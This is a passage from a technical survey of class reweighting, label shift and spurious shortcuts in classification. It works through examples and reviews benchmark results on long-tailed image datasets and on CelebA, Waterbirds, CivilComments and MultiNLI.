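Oatmeal appears harmful when the model is fitted to the whole population (slope +1.4) but protective when it is fitted to equal numbers of ill and healthy people (slope −0.83). The fit of a logistic regression depends most on inputs whose probabilities are near one half. In the whole population, only people with a family history have more than a tiny risk, so they determine the slope. Balancing raises everyone's log-odds by about 3.8, so people without a family history begin to influence the slope too.

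In both samples, the true effect of oatmeal is −5 in one family-history group and +3 in the other. Only the model's compromise between these two effects has changed. So class weights can make a misspecified model rely more or less on a shortcut, and the theory doesn't predict which. A neural network, despite its flexibility, can still be misspecified in this sense if it has too little data or if its features are frozen and a linear layer is fitted on top. King and Zeng note that when the model may be wrong, weighting the sample back to the population frequencies is slightly more robust than correcting the intercept.

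### Weights that do remove the association

The weights of Makar and colleagues, introduced in the first section, make class and shortcut independent. They follow from a target that keeps both marginals, so that each group has the share p(y) · p(a). Dividing this by the group's actual share gives:

u(y, a) = p(y) · p(a) / p(y, a) = p(a) / p(a|y).

The training shares cancel in the weighted loss, as they do with class weights under label shift, which leaves the loss on a dataset with no association between the shortcut and the label. Unless the shortcut was already uninformative, the second form of the weight, p(a) / p(a|y), depends on a, so no set of class weights can match it. The table shows both kinds of weight for the 75/25 example.

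| Class | Shortcut points to | Share of training data | Class weight | Joint weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | Common | 71.25% | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Common | Rare | 3.75% | 0.67 | 5.50 |
| Rare | Rare | 23.75% | 2.00 | 0.29 |
| Rare | Common | 1.25% | 2.00 | 14.50 |

With the joint weights, the shortcut points to the common class in 72.5% of the examples in each class, so its term in the log-odds is zero. The prior term is still 1.10, because the classes still make up 75% and 25% of the total weight. The log-odds are 2.48 when the core feature points to the common class and −0.29 when it points to the rare one, so the classifier follows the core feature. Its accuracy is 80% regardless of how the shortcut is distributed at test.

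Makar and colleagues prove this more generally. They assume that the class affects the input only through a core part of the input that the shortcut doesn't influence. Under this assumption, the best predictor on the weighted distribution depends only on that core part. Its expected loss is the same for every p(a|y), as long as p(y) doesn't change, and no other predictor with that property has a lower loss.

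The joint weights divide by p(y, a), so every combination of class and shortcut must occur in training. Rare combinations are also a problem because their weights are large. In the example, 1.25% of the training data carry 18% of the total weight. By a standard approximation, which divides the sample size by the mean squared weight, 1,000 examples with joint weights are worth about 240 unweighted ones, compared with 750 for class weights. Makar and colleagues therefore add a penalty that pushes the network's internal features to have the same distribution for both values of the shortcut. They show that the classifier would be biased with the penalty alone and noisy with the weights alone.

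Counting groups becomes impractical when the shortcut is continuous or has many dimensions. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) uses permutation weighting instead. This method shuffles the class labels in a second copy of the data, which breaks any link between class and shortcut. A classifier trained to tell the two copies apart then estimates p(y) · p(a) / p(y, a) for each example.

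Joint weights do not change the class frequencies, so label shift needs a separate correction. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) first sets weights within each class to deal with the shortcut, then rescales them so that all classes have the same total weight. The class totals could also match known test frequencies or the original training frequencies.

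### The pair of class and shortcut as the label

All of these weights are special cases of one formula, which follows from the approach of Sun and colleagues described in the previous section, with groups as labels. They call its assumption expanded label shift. If q is the test distribution, the correct weight for each group is q(y, a) / p(y, a), and different targets give different weights:

- q(y, a) = q(y) · p(a|y) gives q(y) / p(y), which is an ordinary class weight.
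- q(y, a) = p(y) · p(a) gives the joint weight.
- q(y, a) equal for all groups gives group reweighting.

Class reweighting is therefore the right correction when p(a|y) is the same in training and test, and only then.

The same ratio corrects the predictions of a network trained on the pairs:

q(y, a|x) ∝ p(y, a|x) · q(y, a) / p(y, a).

Summing the results over a gives each class's probability. The correction can also go into the training loss, as with logit adjustment. Sun and colleagues subtract log p(y, a) from each pair's score to target a distribution with equally common groups, or log [p(y, a) / (p(y) · p(a))] to keep the marginals p(y) and p(a).

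Their main method instead estimates q(y, a) from unlabelled test data and uses the shortcut as much as the test distribution warrants. If the shortcut in the 75/25 example reversed and agreed with the class only 5% of the time, the original classifier would get 5% right and one that uses only the core feature would get 80%. A classifier corrected with the new group frequencies would treat the shortcut as evidence for the opposite class and get 95%. If the shortcut were uninformative, the corrected classifier would do no better than the core feature alone. Sun and colleagues find this U-shaped pattern in experiments with coloured digits and chest X-rays. They acknowledge that using the shortcut this way may be unacceptable when it is a trait such as a patient's sex.

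Balancing the groups produces a classifier that is unaffected by the shortcut when the association is "purely spurious", which roughly means that some part of the input contains all the information about the class and is not affected by the shortcut. Sun and colleagues give a minimal example where balancing fails, in which the input is a single bit that equals 1 if the class is 1, or the shortcut is 1, or both. When the class is 0, the input equals the shortcut, so any classifier that uses the input will treat the two values of the shortcut differently. Something similar could happen with the birds if water hid their feet. The condition is easier to satisfy for rich inputs such as images and long texts.

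### A correction that varies with the shortcut

Statisticians have reached the same conclusion without neural networks. Teisseyre and Mielniczuk (2025), in *A generalized approach to label shift*, consider a disease whose rate depends on age, in a population with equal numbers of younger and older people. In the training data, 20% of younger people and 40% of older people are ill. In the test data, the rates are 10% and 50%. The overall rate is 30% in both, so p(y) does not change, and methods designed for label shift miss the changes within each age group.

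The right correction multiplies the old class probability by q(y|a) / p(y|a), where a is the age group, and then renormalises. In log-odds, that means subtracting 0.81 for younger people and adding 0.41 for older people, so no single constant can correct both groups.

Cheng and colleagues call their version of the assumption group-label shift. They model the ratio of test to training densities as exp(α_y + β_y · a), and the difference between the test and training log-odds is then

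(α_1 − α_0) + (β_1 − β_0) · a.

Ordinary label shift is the case where β_0 and β_1 are both zero, which makes the difference a constant. The paper also shows when unlabelled test data are enough to estimate the parameters. The training data must not determine the class of any input with certainty, and the remaining features must carry some information about the class within enough of the groups, which means both groups for a shortcut with two values. If waterbirds and landbirds looked identical against water, nobody could tell from unlabelled photographs how many of each there were.

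In the training data for their simulation, the two classes are equally common, and the group feature agrees with one class 80% of the time and with the other 20%. In the test data, the second class makes up 40% of examples and the association is reversed. With 500 labelled training examples and 500 unlabelled test examples, the uncorrected classifier is 53.5% accurate. The group-dependent correction raises this to 84.2%, close to the 85.3% of a classifier that had access to the test labels. The simulation assumes a correctly specified training model, so the correction may work less well on real data. Because the training classes are balanced, inverse-frequency class weights would all equal 1 and accuracy would stay at 53.5%.

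### Are the two problems equivalent?

Mehta (2025), in *When Are Learning Biases Equivalent?*, argues that a spurious correlation and an imbalance can do the same damage, and that a method made for one can therefore transfer to the other. If this held for class imbalance in the ordinary sense, class weights might be expected to help with shortcuts. The claim rests on a formula that relates the strength of the correlation,

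α = p(a=1|y=1) − p(a=1|y=0),

to an imbalance ratio r:

r = p(y=1, a=1) / p(y=0, a=1) ≈ [(1 + α) / (1 − α)] · [p(y=1) / p(y=0)].

Here r is the ratio of the classes among examples with one value of the shortcut, not the ratio of the class sizes. In the bird data α is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the formula gives 9 × 0.25 = 2.25, which is the ratio of 180 waterbirds to 80 landbirds on water. When the shortcut is equally reliable in both classes, as it is here, the formula is Bayes' rule, so it gives r exactly. When the reliabilities differ, the formula can be far off. If a = 1 in 50% of one class and 1% of the other, and the classes are equally common, r is 50 but the formula gives 2.9.

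Class weights don't reduce this imbalance either. They remove the factor p(y=1) / p(y=0) and keep the factor that depends on α. For the birds, removing the first factor raises the ratio on water from 2.25 to 9.

Mehta also presents a theorem that compares the same classifier on two datasets. It defines bias as the mutual information between the prediction and the shortcut given the true class, and bounds the difference in worst-group accuracy by the difference in bias. This bias measures whether errors depend on the shortcut, not how many errors there are. For example, a classifier could be always right on one dataset but misclassify half of each group on another, because half the examples of each class there look like the other class. Its bias is zero on both datasets, but its worst-group accuracy is 100% on the first and 50% on the second, so the bound cannot hold in general.

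The experiments compare six pairs of problems, and the predicted and observed differences in worst-group accuracy agree to within about half a point. One pair compares coloured digits at α = 0.95 with data that has a 10-to-1 imbalance, although the formula for equally common classes gives 39 to 1. Mehta transfers two methods between problems, both of which use group labels: GroupDRO, which trains on whichever group currently has the highest loss, and deep feature reweighting, which refits a network's last layer on group-balanced data. None of the transfer experiments applies class weights to a shortcut.

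Class imbalance and a shortcut can reduce accuracy equally but need different fixes, as two small training sets show. In one, 95% of the examples belong to the common class and the shortcut is uninformative. In the other, the classes are equally common and the shortcut agrees with the class 95% of the time. Both have a core feature that predicts the class correctly 80% of the time. Each training set has a misleading term of log 19 = 2.94 in its log-odds, which outweighs the core feature's 1.39. The table gives balanced accuracy on a test set where the classes are equally common and the shortcut is uninformative.

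| Training set | Plain training | Class weights | Joint weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal classes, uninformative shortcut | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Equal classes, 95% reliable shortcut | 50% | 50% | 80% |

Plain training has 0% worst-group accuracy both when the classes are unequal and when there is a shortcut. Class weights fix only the unequal classes, and joint weights fix only the shortcut.

The two problems are connected through small samples. Hackstein and Bender (2025), in *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations*, point out that a rare class makes accidental shortcuts likely. An irrelevant feature present in half of all images takes the same value in all n examples of the rare class with probability 2^(1−n). With 1,000 such features, about 62 would be constant across the rare class by chance if it had 5 examples, and about 2 if it had 10. Extra examples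 of the common class help expose these coincidences, up to a point, but class weights add no examples.

Hackstein and Bender trained networks to recognise smiles in photographs of celebrities, with 100 images in the rare class and 1,000 in the common one. Balancing the classes within each training batch raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, only from 77.2% to 77.6%. They then altered images just enough to flip the network's prediction, had a second model label the results, and trained the network further on them. This corrects the network when an irrelevant change flips its prediction, and the score rose to 89.6%. Part of that gain may come from the second model, which had learned from better data. With 3,000 images in the common class, balancing helped more, from 74.9% to 81.3%, but training on altered images still gave a higher score, 88.4%.

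## Benchmarks with skewed training labels and balanced test labels

Among common benchmarks, those for long-tailed image recognition come closest to the theory's conditions. A few classes have many training images and most have few, while the test set has the same number of images for every class. The label marginal therefore changes in a known way, and with enough data, class weights and logit adjustment should give the same classifier. In experiments, however, correcting the scores or refitting the final layer has usually worked better than weighting the loss from the start of training.

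### The four datasets

CIFAR-10-LT and CIFAR-100-LT are cut-down versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small photographs with equal classes. Cao, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss*, remove training images so that class sizes decay exponentially, and leave the test images alone. If the classes are numbered from 0 to K − 1 and ρ is the ratio of the largest class to the smallest, class k keeps

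n_k = n_0 · ρ^(−k/(K−1))

images. Removing images at random within a class does not change p(x|y), so label shift holds by construction. ImageNet-LT is a similar cut of the much larger ImageNet. iNaturalist 2018 consists of photographs of species and is long-tailed without any cutting, because people photograph some species far more often than others.

| Dataset | Classes | Largest and smallest class | Ratio | Training images | Test images per class |
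|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-LT | 10 | 5,000 and 50 | 100 | about 12,400 | 1,000 |
| CIFAR-100-LT | 100 | 500 and 5 | 100 | about 10,800 | 100 |
| ImageNet-LT | 1,000 | 1,280 and 5 | 256 | 115,846 | 50 |
| iNaturalist 2018 | 8,142 | 1,000 and 2 | 500 | 437,513 | 3 |

The sizes of the two larger datasets come from *Class Confidence Aware Reweighting for Long Tailed Learning* (2026). The CIFAR datasets also have less imbalanced versions, often with a ratio of 10. Since the test classes are equally common, average accuracy equals balanced accuracy on all four datasets.

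### The original results

Cao and colleagues introduced delayed reweighting, which trains the network without class weights at first and adds them late in training, after the learning rate (the size of each update) has dropped. On iNaturalist, the weights apply only in the last 30 of 90 passes through the data.

In *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*, Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019) use a method called classifier retraining, which learns the features and the classifier in separate stages. They train a network without any balancing, freeze its features, and then fit a new final linear layer on the same training images, sampling each class equally often.

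The table shows accuracy with plain training, then with each method. Cao and colleagues reported the CIFAR results for the first three methods and the iNaturalist result for delayed reweighting. Kang and colleagues reported the ImageNet-LT result for sampling and both results for classifier retraining. The logit adjustment results are from that method's original experiments, with the adjustment built into the loss.

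| Method | CIFAR-10-LT | CIFAR-100-LT | ImageNet-LT | iNaturalist 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class weights from the start | 70.4 → 72.4 | 38.3 → 34.0 | – | – |
| Class-balanced sampling from the start | 70.4 → 70.6 | 38.3 → 33.4 | 44.4 → 45.1 | – |
| Delayed reweighting | 70.4 → 74.9 | 38.3 → 40.7 | – | 57.1 → 63.7 |
| Logit adjustment | 72.8 → 77.7 | 38.4 → 43.9 | 46.9 → 51.1 | 61.3 → 66.4 |
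| Classifier retraining | – | – | 44.4 → 49.6 | 65.8 → 68.2 |

Results are comparable only within a cell, because accuracy with plain training on iNaturalist ranges from 57.1% to 65.8%, a wider spread than the gain from any of the methods. Part of this spread comes from training length: Kang and colleagues get 61.7% after 90 passes and 65.8% after 200. They also report that they could not reproduce Cao and colleagues' iNaturalist numbers. The weights and sampling rates in the CIFAR columns are slightly less extreme than inverse frequency. Earlier work had proposed this milder version because full inverse-frequency weights did badly on common classes.

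Weighting from the start does worst when there are many classes and the rarest have only a handful of images. On CIFAR-100-LT, it lowers accuracy by 4.3 points at an imbalance ratio of 100 but raises it by 1.4 points at a ratio of 10. In a harsher version, where half the classes have 100 times as many images as the other half, it lowers accuracy from 38.6% to 21.3%, while delaying the weights gives 41.1%.

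Ordinary class weights can still work well on an easier problem. Cao and colleagues also removed 90% of the negative film reviews from a training set, leaving ten positive reviews for every negative one. Inverse-frequency weights raised balanced accuracy from 63.2% to 76.3%. Accuracy on negative reviews rose from 29.2% to 57.9%, while accuracy on positive reviews fell by only 2.3 points.

### Rare classes gain and common classes lose

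An average over all classes hides this exchange, so papers usually report three groups of classes as well. Kang and colleagues call a class common ("many-shot") if it has more than 100 training images and rare ("few-shot") if it has fewer than 20. These are their results on ImageNet-LT:

| Method | Common | Medium | Rare | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 65.9% | 37.5% | 7.7% | 44.4% |
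| Class-balanced sampling from the start | 61.8% | 40.1% | 15.5% | 45.1% |
| Classifier retraining | 61.8% | 46.2% | 27.4% | 49.6% |
| Rescaled classifier weights | 59.1% | 46.9% | 30.7% | 49.4% |

Balanced sampling and classifier retraining both lower accuracy on the common classes by 4.1 points, but retraining raises it far more on the others. Rare classes make up about 14% of the 1,000 classes, so their gain of nearly 20 points from retraining adds 2.7 points to the average. The medium classes add 4.2 points, and the common classes subtract 1.6.

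The method in the last row requires no further training. After plain training, the final layer has one vector of weights per class. Kang and colleagues found that these vectors tend to be longer for larger classes, and longer vectors produce larger scores. Dividing each vector by a power of its own length, with the power chosen on validation data, gives about the same accuracy as retraining. The features from plain training were evidently good enough for a final layer to recognise many more images from rare classes than the original one did.

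The trade-off is smaller on iNaturalist, where retraining lowers accuracy on common species from 75.7% to 73.2% and raises it on rare species from 61.7% to 66.1%.

Higher accuracy on rare classes comes with more false alarms. *Invariant Feature Learning for Generalized Long-Tailed Classification* (Tang, Tao and colleagues, 2022) also reports precision, the share of a class's predictions that are correct. On the paper's own long-tailed version of ImageNet, logit adjustment raises accuracy on rare classes from 14.4% to 31.5% but lowers their precision from 56.7% to 36.0%. On common classes, accuracy falls and precision rises. Moving the decision threshold would produce this pattern without any improvement in the features.

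### Why loss weights gain less

Weights applied from the start affect the features as well as the final layer. Cao and colleagues tested this on a version of CIFAR-10 in which five classes had 100 times as many images as the other five. They compared plain training, class weights and resampling by taking each network before its learning rate dropped and fitting a new linear classifier to its features on balanced data. The features from plain training gave the best results. Kang and colleagues found something similar when they started from a plainly trained network and continued with balancing. Retraining only the final layer gave 49.5% accuracy on ImageNet-LT, while retraining the whole network gave 46.3%, with lower accuracy on both common and rare classes.

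Very large weights also make training difficult. With inverse-frequency weights on ImageNet-LT, one image from the smallest class counts as much as 256 images from the largest. Cao and colleagues had to raise the learning rate gradually at the start for reweighting to work. In their most extreme setting, the reweighted network underfitted, while the resampled one overfitted the few rare images repeated in training. Delayed weights act on a network that already has useful features, and the low learning rate keeps its parameters from changing much. Cao and colleagues offer this as an intuition and say they have no full theoretical explanation.

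Logit adjustment after training avoids both problems because it doesn't change the trained network. Applying the adjustment in the training loss does affect the features the network learns, but it never multiplies an example's loss by a factor in the hundreds. The effect of loss weights can also fade over long training.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

The ranking has held up in a comparison under matched conditions. *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) trained each method three times with the same code. Balanced Softmax is another name for the logit-adjusted loss.

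| Method | CIFAR-100-LT: all | Common | Rare | ImageNet-LT: all | Common | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 37.3% | 65.9% | 9.9% | 46.0% | 68.8% | 22.4% |
| Classifier retraining | 39.6% | 64.7% | 14.8% | 49.4% | 65.2% | 32.5% |
| Balanced Softmax | 40.7% | 61.9% | 19.9% | 51.0% | 63.6% | 38.2% |
| Balanced Softmax, then retraining | 41.1% | 57.2% | 25.1% | 49.4% | 54.5% | 45.1% |

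The overall figures are consistent with a split of the classes into equal thirds. "Rare" therefore seems to cover more classes here than in Kang and colleagues' paper, so the two sets of rare-class figures are not comparable. The comparison does not include plain class weights.

The last row is Terven and colleagues' proposed method. It improves accuracy on rare classes on every dataset they tried, but lowers overall accuracy on ImageNet-LT by 1.6 points. According to the theory, it corrects for class size twice, because the second stage samples the classes equally and also keeps the log-frequency term in the loss. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) shows the same effect on CIFAR-100-LT. The paper adds its own image augmentation to each method. Overall accuracy is 45.8% with balanced sampling, 47.2% with logit adjustment, and 45.0% with both. Using both gives the best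 accuracy on rare classes (31.4%) and by far the worst on common ones (48.7%).

None of these simple methods is state of the art. Terven and colleagues list published accuracies of up to 56.5% on CIFAR-100-LT and 60.4% on ImageNet-LT, from methods that differ in network, training length and augmentation. Recent comparisons, such as *Semantic-guided Fine-tuning of Foundation Model for Long-tailed Visual Recognition* (2025), also include large pretrained models fine-tuned on the long-tailed data.

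Reweighting is now used mostly alongside other methods. *Class Confidence Aware Reweighting for Long Tailed Learning* applies its weights on top of a logit-adjusted loss, and *Rethinking Loss Reweighting for Imbalance Learning as an Inverse Problem* (2026) reports further gains from adding a new weighting scheme to strong existing methods. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) corrects the scores instead, using an estimate of the class frequencies that a trained network has implicitly learned, which can differ from those in the training data. This correction adds 0.5 points to classifier retraining on ImageNet-LT and 1.3 on iNaturalist.

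Loss weights can also outperform score correction outside image recognition. *Rethinking Class Imbalance for Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) compares six losses on single-cell data. A class-balanced loss raised recall on rare classes by 5.4 points and precision by 3.1. Logit adjustment raised recall by a similar amount but had the lowest rare-class precision of the six. So the advantage of score correction on image benchmarks, where accuracy is usually the only measure, may not carry over to tasks where false alarms matter.

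### RLSbench: when the inputs change as well

Outside benchmarks, class frequencies rarely change alone. *RLSbench* (Garg, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of COVID-19, where the share of positive cases changed along with treatments, the ages of the infected and the virus itself. The benchmark covers "relaxed label shift", in which p(y) can change freely and p(x|y) changes somewhat.

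RLSbench has 560 pairs of training and test distributions, built from 14 datasets of images, text and tables. In most pairs the inputs change naturally, for example because tumour slides come from a different hospital or satellite pictures from later years. Garg and colleagues then resample the test data to change the class frequencies by varying amounts. The training classes are mostly close to balanced, and the method has to estimate the test frequencies from unlabelled data, whereas the long-tailed benchmarks have skewed training classes and a test set known to be balanced.

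The benchmark compares plain training with domain adaptation methods, which use unlabelled test data to adjust a network to new inputs. Garg and colleagues add two corrections for the label marginal:

1. During training, they sample the classes equally, using the network's own predictions as class labels for the unlabelled data.
2. After training, they estimate the test frequencies, by default with a regularised form of the confusion-matrix method, and rescale the predicted probabilities to match.

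Together, the corrections often add 2 to 10 points to an adaptation method's score when class frequencies change a lot, and change it by less than 0.5 points when the frequencies stay the same. Part of the gain offsets harm caused by the adaptation methods. Without the corrections, nearly all of them do worse than plain training on the image datasets when the label shift is most severe. On text, plain training with only the second correction does best overall.

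Correcting the label marginal is therefore still worthwhile when p(x|y) is only roughly stable, even though the estimators assume it is fixed. But when the class frequencies have barely changed, the second correction slightly hurts three of the adaptation methods. How well the estimates work also depends on how the inputs have changed, and Garg and colleagues have no theory that predicts this. The choice of rule for when to stop training makes about as much difference as the corrections, around 2 points on images and 8 on tabular data.

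### No labels for the shortcut

CIFAR-LT, ImageNet-LT and iNaturalist have no labels for backgrounds or other possible shortcuts, and their test images resemble the training images within each class. A shortcut that works in training therefore also works at test time. Tang and colleagues give the example of tractors, which often appear in fields. A classifier that relies on the field will mistake some harvesters for tractors. Raising the score for "harvester" can correct some of these mistakes even though the classifier still relies on the field.

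Tang and colleagues built ImageNet-GLT to test changes in appearance within each class as well as changes in class frequency. They grouped the images of each class into six clusters by appearance and made a second test set with equal numbers from each cluster. When only the class frequencies change, accuracy is 42.5% with plain training, 45.9% with classifier retraining and 46.5% with logit adjustment. When the mix of clusters changes as well, the figures are 34.8%, 37.6% and 37.8%. Both corrections keep most of their gain over plain training, but neither reduces the loss from the change in appearance, which is nearly 8 points for plain training and more than 8 for the other two.

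Tang and colleagues also tried a training set with equal classes, so that only the mix of clusters changed. Retraining gave 41.6%, against 41.7% for plain training. This similarity was almost inevitable because balanced sampling is the same as ordinary sampling when the classes are already equal. They also clustered each class separately, so the clusters do not identify a feature that two classes share, such as a field behind both tractors and harvesters. ImageNet-GLT can show that a change in appearance hurts accuracy, but measuring reliance on a particular shortcut requires test images with labels for that shortcut.

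## Four shortcut benchmarks: what the counts predict and what was measured

CelebA, Waterbirds, CivilComments and MultiNLI, which all have labels for a shortcut feature, have become the usual datasets for testing methods against shortcuts. Idrissi and colleagues tried class reweighting on all four, and much of its reputation as a defence against shortcuts comes from their results. The group counts alone roughly predict that class weights should help most on CivilComments, less on CelebA, little on Waterbirds and not at all on MultiNLI. The measured gains follow that order, but only the gain on CivilComments is clearly larger than the noise.

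### The datasets and their counts

CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, and the task is to tell whether the person has blond hair. The shortcut is gender, because nearly all the blond people in the dataset are women. Waterbirds, described in the first section, contains images of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds.

In CivilComments, a classifier must label comments on online articles as toxic or not. At least ten crowdworkers rated each comment. The shortcut is whether the comment mentions one of eight identities, such as female, Muslim or Black. Comments that mention one are toxic about twice as often as the rest, so a classifier may learn to flag harmless comments that mention an identity. The "coarse" version used here has a single yes-or-no label for whether a comment mentions any of these identities.

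Each MultiNLI example is a pair of sentences in which the second contradicts the first, follows from it (entailment) or does neither (neutral). The shortcut is a negation word ("no", "never", "nobody" or "nothing") in the second sentence, because these words are much more common in contradictions.

| Dataset | Class | Training examples | Share of training set | Share of test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
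| CelebA | Blond | 22,880 women, 1,387 men | 14.9% | 13.3% |
| | Not blond | 71,629 women, 66,874 men | 85.1% | 86.7% |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird | 1,057 on water, 56 on land | 23.2% | 22.2% |
| | Landbird | 184 on water, 3,498 on land | 76.8% | 77.8% |
| CivilComments | Toxic | 17,784 with an identity, 12,731 without | 11.3% | 11.4% |
| | Not toxic | 90,337 with an identity, 148,186 without | 88.7% | 88.6% |
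| MultiNLI | Contradiction | 11,158 with negation, 57,498 without | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| | Entailment | 1,521 with negation, 67,376 without | 33.4% | 33.5% |
| | Neutral | 1,992 with negation, 66,630 without | 33.3% | 33.2% |

The training counts come from Idrissi and colleagues, with two Waterbirds group labels corrected. Their table labels the largest group, with 3,498 images, as waterbirds on water and the smallest, with 56, as landbirds on water. LaBonte and colleagues list the same counts as landbirds on land and waterbirds on land, and Sagawa and colleagues, who made the dataset, also describe the 56 as waterbirds on land. The test shares are calculated from LaBonte and colleagues' counts, except for Waterbirds. For that dataset they list 2,225 landbirds on each background, but *ExMap* (2024) gives 2,255, which fits the test set's total of 5,794.

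None of the four datasets has an appreciable label shift. Sagawa and colleagues pooled the available MultiNLI data and split it at random, and *WILDS* (2020), the benchmark collection that includes CivilComments, assigned articles to the training and test sets at random. CelebA's official split changes the share of blond people by less than two points. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) notes that only Waterbirds has a shift between training and held-out data, and that shift is in the backgrounds. In the first section's table, Waterbirds therefore counts as shortcut shift only, and the other three count as no shift.

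Label shift therefore does not justify balanced class weights here, because the correct label-shift weights would all be close to one. Balanced weights should usually lower average accuracy. But these benchmarks measure worst-group accuracy, and class weights can raise that even without label shift if the worst group belongs to a rare class.

### What class weights do to the counts

In CelebA there are 5.71 times as many non-blond people as blond ones, so balanced weights multiply the odds of "blond" by 5.71 for both men and women. Among men, the odds rise from 1,387/66,874 = 0.021 to 0.118, and the share of blond people rises from 2.0% to 10.6%. The same calculation for the other groups gives:

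| Dataset | Share of examples that are | Among | Before | After | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Blond | Women | 24.2% | 64.6% | 15 |
| | | Men | 2.0% | 10.6% | |
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds | Water backgrounds | 85.2% | 95.0% | 359 |
| | | Land backgrounds | 1.6% | 5.0% | |
| CivilComments | Toxic | Comments with an identity | 16.4% | 60.6% | 2.3 |
| | | Other comments | 7.9% | 40.2% | |
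| MultiNLI | Contradictions | Pairs with negation | 76.1% | 76.1% | 7.4 |
| | | Other pairs | 30.0% | 30.1% | |

The odds ratios stay the same, as the theory requires. MultiNLI barely changes because its three class weights all lie within 0.3% of one.

On two of the datasets, class weights even increase the shortcut's effect on decisions. A classifier that could see only a person's gender would label everyone in CelebA "not blond" after plain training, but with class weights it would label every woman blond. A classifier that could see only whether a comment mentions an identity would flag no comments after plain training, but with class weights it would flag every comment that mentions one.

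### A prediction for each dataset

Real classifiers also see core features. Among men, the counts give log-odds of log(66,874/1,387) = 3.88 for "not blond". If the core features are independent of the shortcut within each class, the evidence from a blond man's hair must outweigh those log-odds for him to be classified correctly. Class weights remove the prior term, log 5.71 = 1.74, which leaves the shortcut term of 2.13.

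Class weights also create or increase handicaps in the common class. For a non-blond woman, the counts favour the right answer by 1.14 before weighting and the wrong answer by 0.60 afterwards. The largest handicap in each dataset is therefore a rough guide to worst-group accuracy.

| Dataset | Largest handicap, plain training | Largest handicap, class weights | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | 2.45 (toxic, no identity) | 0.43 (not toxic, identity) | 2.02 |
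| CelebA | 3.88 (blond men) | 2.13 (blond men) | 1.74 |
| Waterbirds | 4.13 (waterbirds on land) | 2.94 (landbirds on water) | 1.19 |
| MultiNLI | 1.99 (entailment with negation) | 2.00 (entailment with negation) | None |

In CivilComments, most of the handicap comes from the rarity of toxic comments, which class weights correct, while in Waterbirds most of it comes from the background. Weighting also raises the handicap of landbirds on water from 1.75 to 2.94, almost equal to that of waterbirds on land, the other group with a mismatched background.

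These figures predict the order of the datasets' gains, but not their size in points. The size depends on how many examples have core evidence weak enough for the change to matter. The calculation also assumes that the network learns the right probabilities for the weighted data, which a network that fits every training example may not do.

### What Idrissi and colleagues measured

The study compared seven methods. Four use no group labels in training: plain training, class reweighting (by changing the sampling rates), class subsetting, and Just Train Twice, which trains a network briefly and then trains a second one with the examples the first got wrong repeated many times. The other three use group labels: group reweighting, group subsetting (cutting every group to the size of the smallest), and GroupDRO.

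Idrissi and colleagues used pretrained networks, a ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text. For each method and dataset, they drew 50 random combinations of hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, weight decay and batch size, and ran each combination five times, for 7,000 training runs in total. They then picked the combination and stopping point with the highest worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels.

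The table gives worst-group accuracy on the test sets, with the standard deviation over the five runs. The last column subtracts the average drop reported when models were instead chosen by average validation accuracy, which needs no group labels.

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean | Mean, chosen without group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 79.7 ± 3.7 | 85.5 ± 1.0 | 67.6 ± 1.2 | 61.3 ± 2.0 | 73.5 | 57.9 |
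| Just Train Twice | 75.6 ± 7.7 | 85.6 ± 0.2 | 67.5 ± 1.9 | 67.8 ± 1.6 | 74.1 | 54.4 |
| Class reweighting | 82.9 ± 2.2 | 86.1 ± 0.7 | 68.0 ± 1.9 | 67.5 ± 0.6 | 76.2 | 63.1 |
| Class subsetting | 79.9 ± 3.3 | 82.4 ± 1.7 | 64.9 ± 1.4 | 51.2 ± 3.0 | 69.6 | 45.2 |
| Group reweighting | 84.3 ± 1.8 | 87.6 ± 1.6 | 69.6 ± 1.0 | 72.0 ± 1.9 | 78.4 | 61.2 |
| Group subsetting | 85.6 ± 2.3 | 89.1 ± 1.1 | 68.9 ± 0.8 | 71.8 ± 1.4 | 78.8 | 68.4 |
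| GroupDRO | 86.9 ± 1.1 | 87.1 ± 3.4 | 78.0 ± 0.7 | 69.9 ± 1.2 | 80.5 | 65.6 |

Compared with plain training, class reweighting gains 6.2 points on CivilComments, 3.2 on CelebA, 0.6 on Waterbirds and 0.4 on MultiNLI. This order matches the prediction, though a random ordering of four datasets would match it one time in 24. The gain is largest where the shortcut is weakest and the classes are most unequal. Waterbirds has by far the strongest shortcut, and reweighting gains almost nothing there. A method that removed shortcuts might be expected to help most on Waterbirds, although plain training already scores 85.5% on it, which leaves less room for improvement.

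### Which differences are noise

Idrissi and colleagues used the Alexander-Govern test, which checks whether several methods have the same mean when their variances differ. Among the four methods without group labels, they report a significant difference only on CivilComments and attribute it to the poor result of class subsetting. Because this test compares all four methods at once, it does not directly test whether class reweighting beats plain training. A t-test of those two methods with unequal variances, computed from the published means and standard deviations, gives a p-value below 0.01 on CivilComments, about 0.14 on CelebA, 0.3 on Waterbirds and 0.7 on MultiNLI.

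These p-values are too low, because the deviations cover only repeated runs with the same hyperparameters and leave out variation from the hyperparameter search. On MultiNLI, class subsetting removes only 309 of 206,175 training pairs, so it should perform like plain training. Yet it scores 2.7 points lower, with a p-value of about 0.01, most likely because its random search of 50 hyperparameter combinations happened to find a worse one. If so, the search alone can produce a gap of about 3 points between methods, which is about the size of the gain on CelebA.

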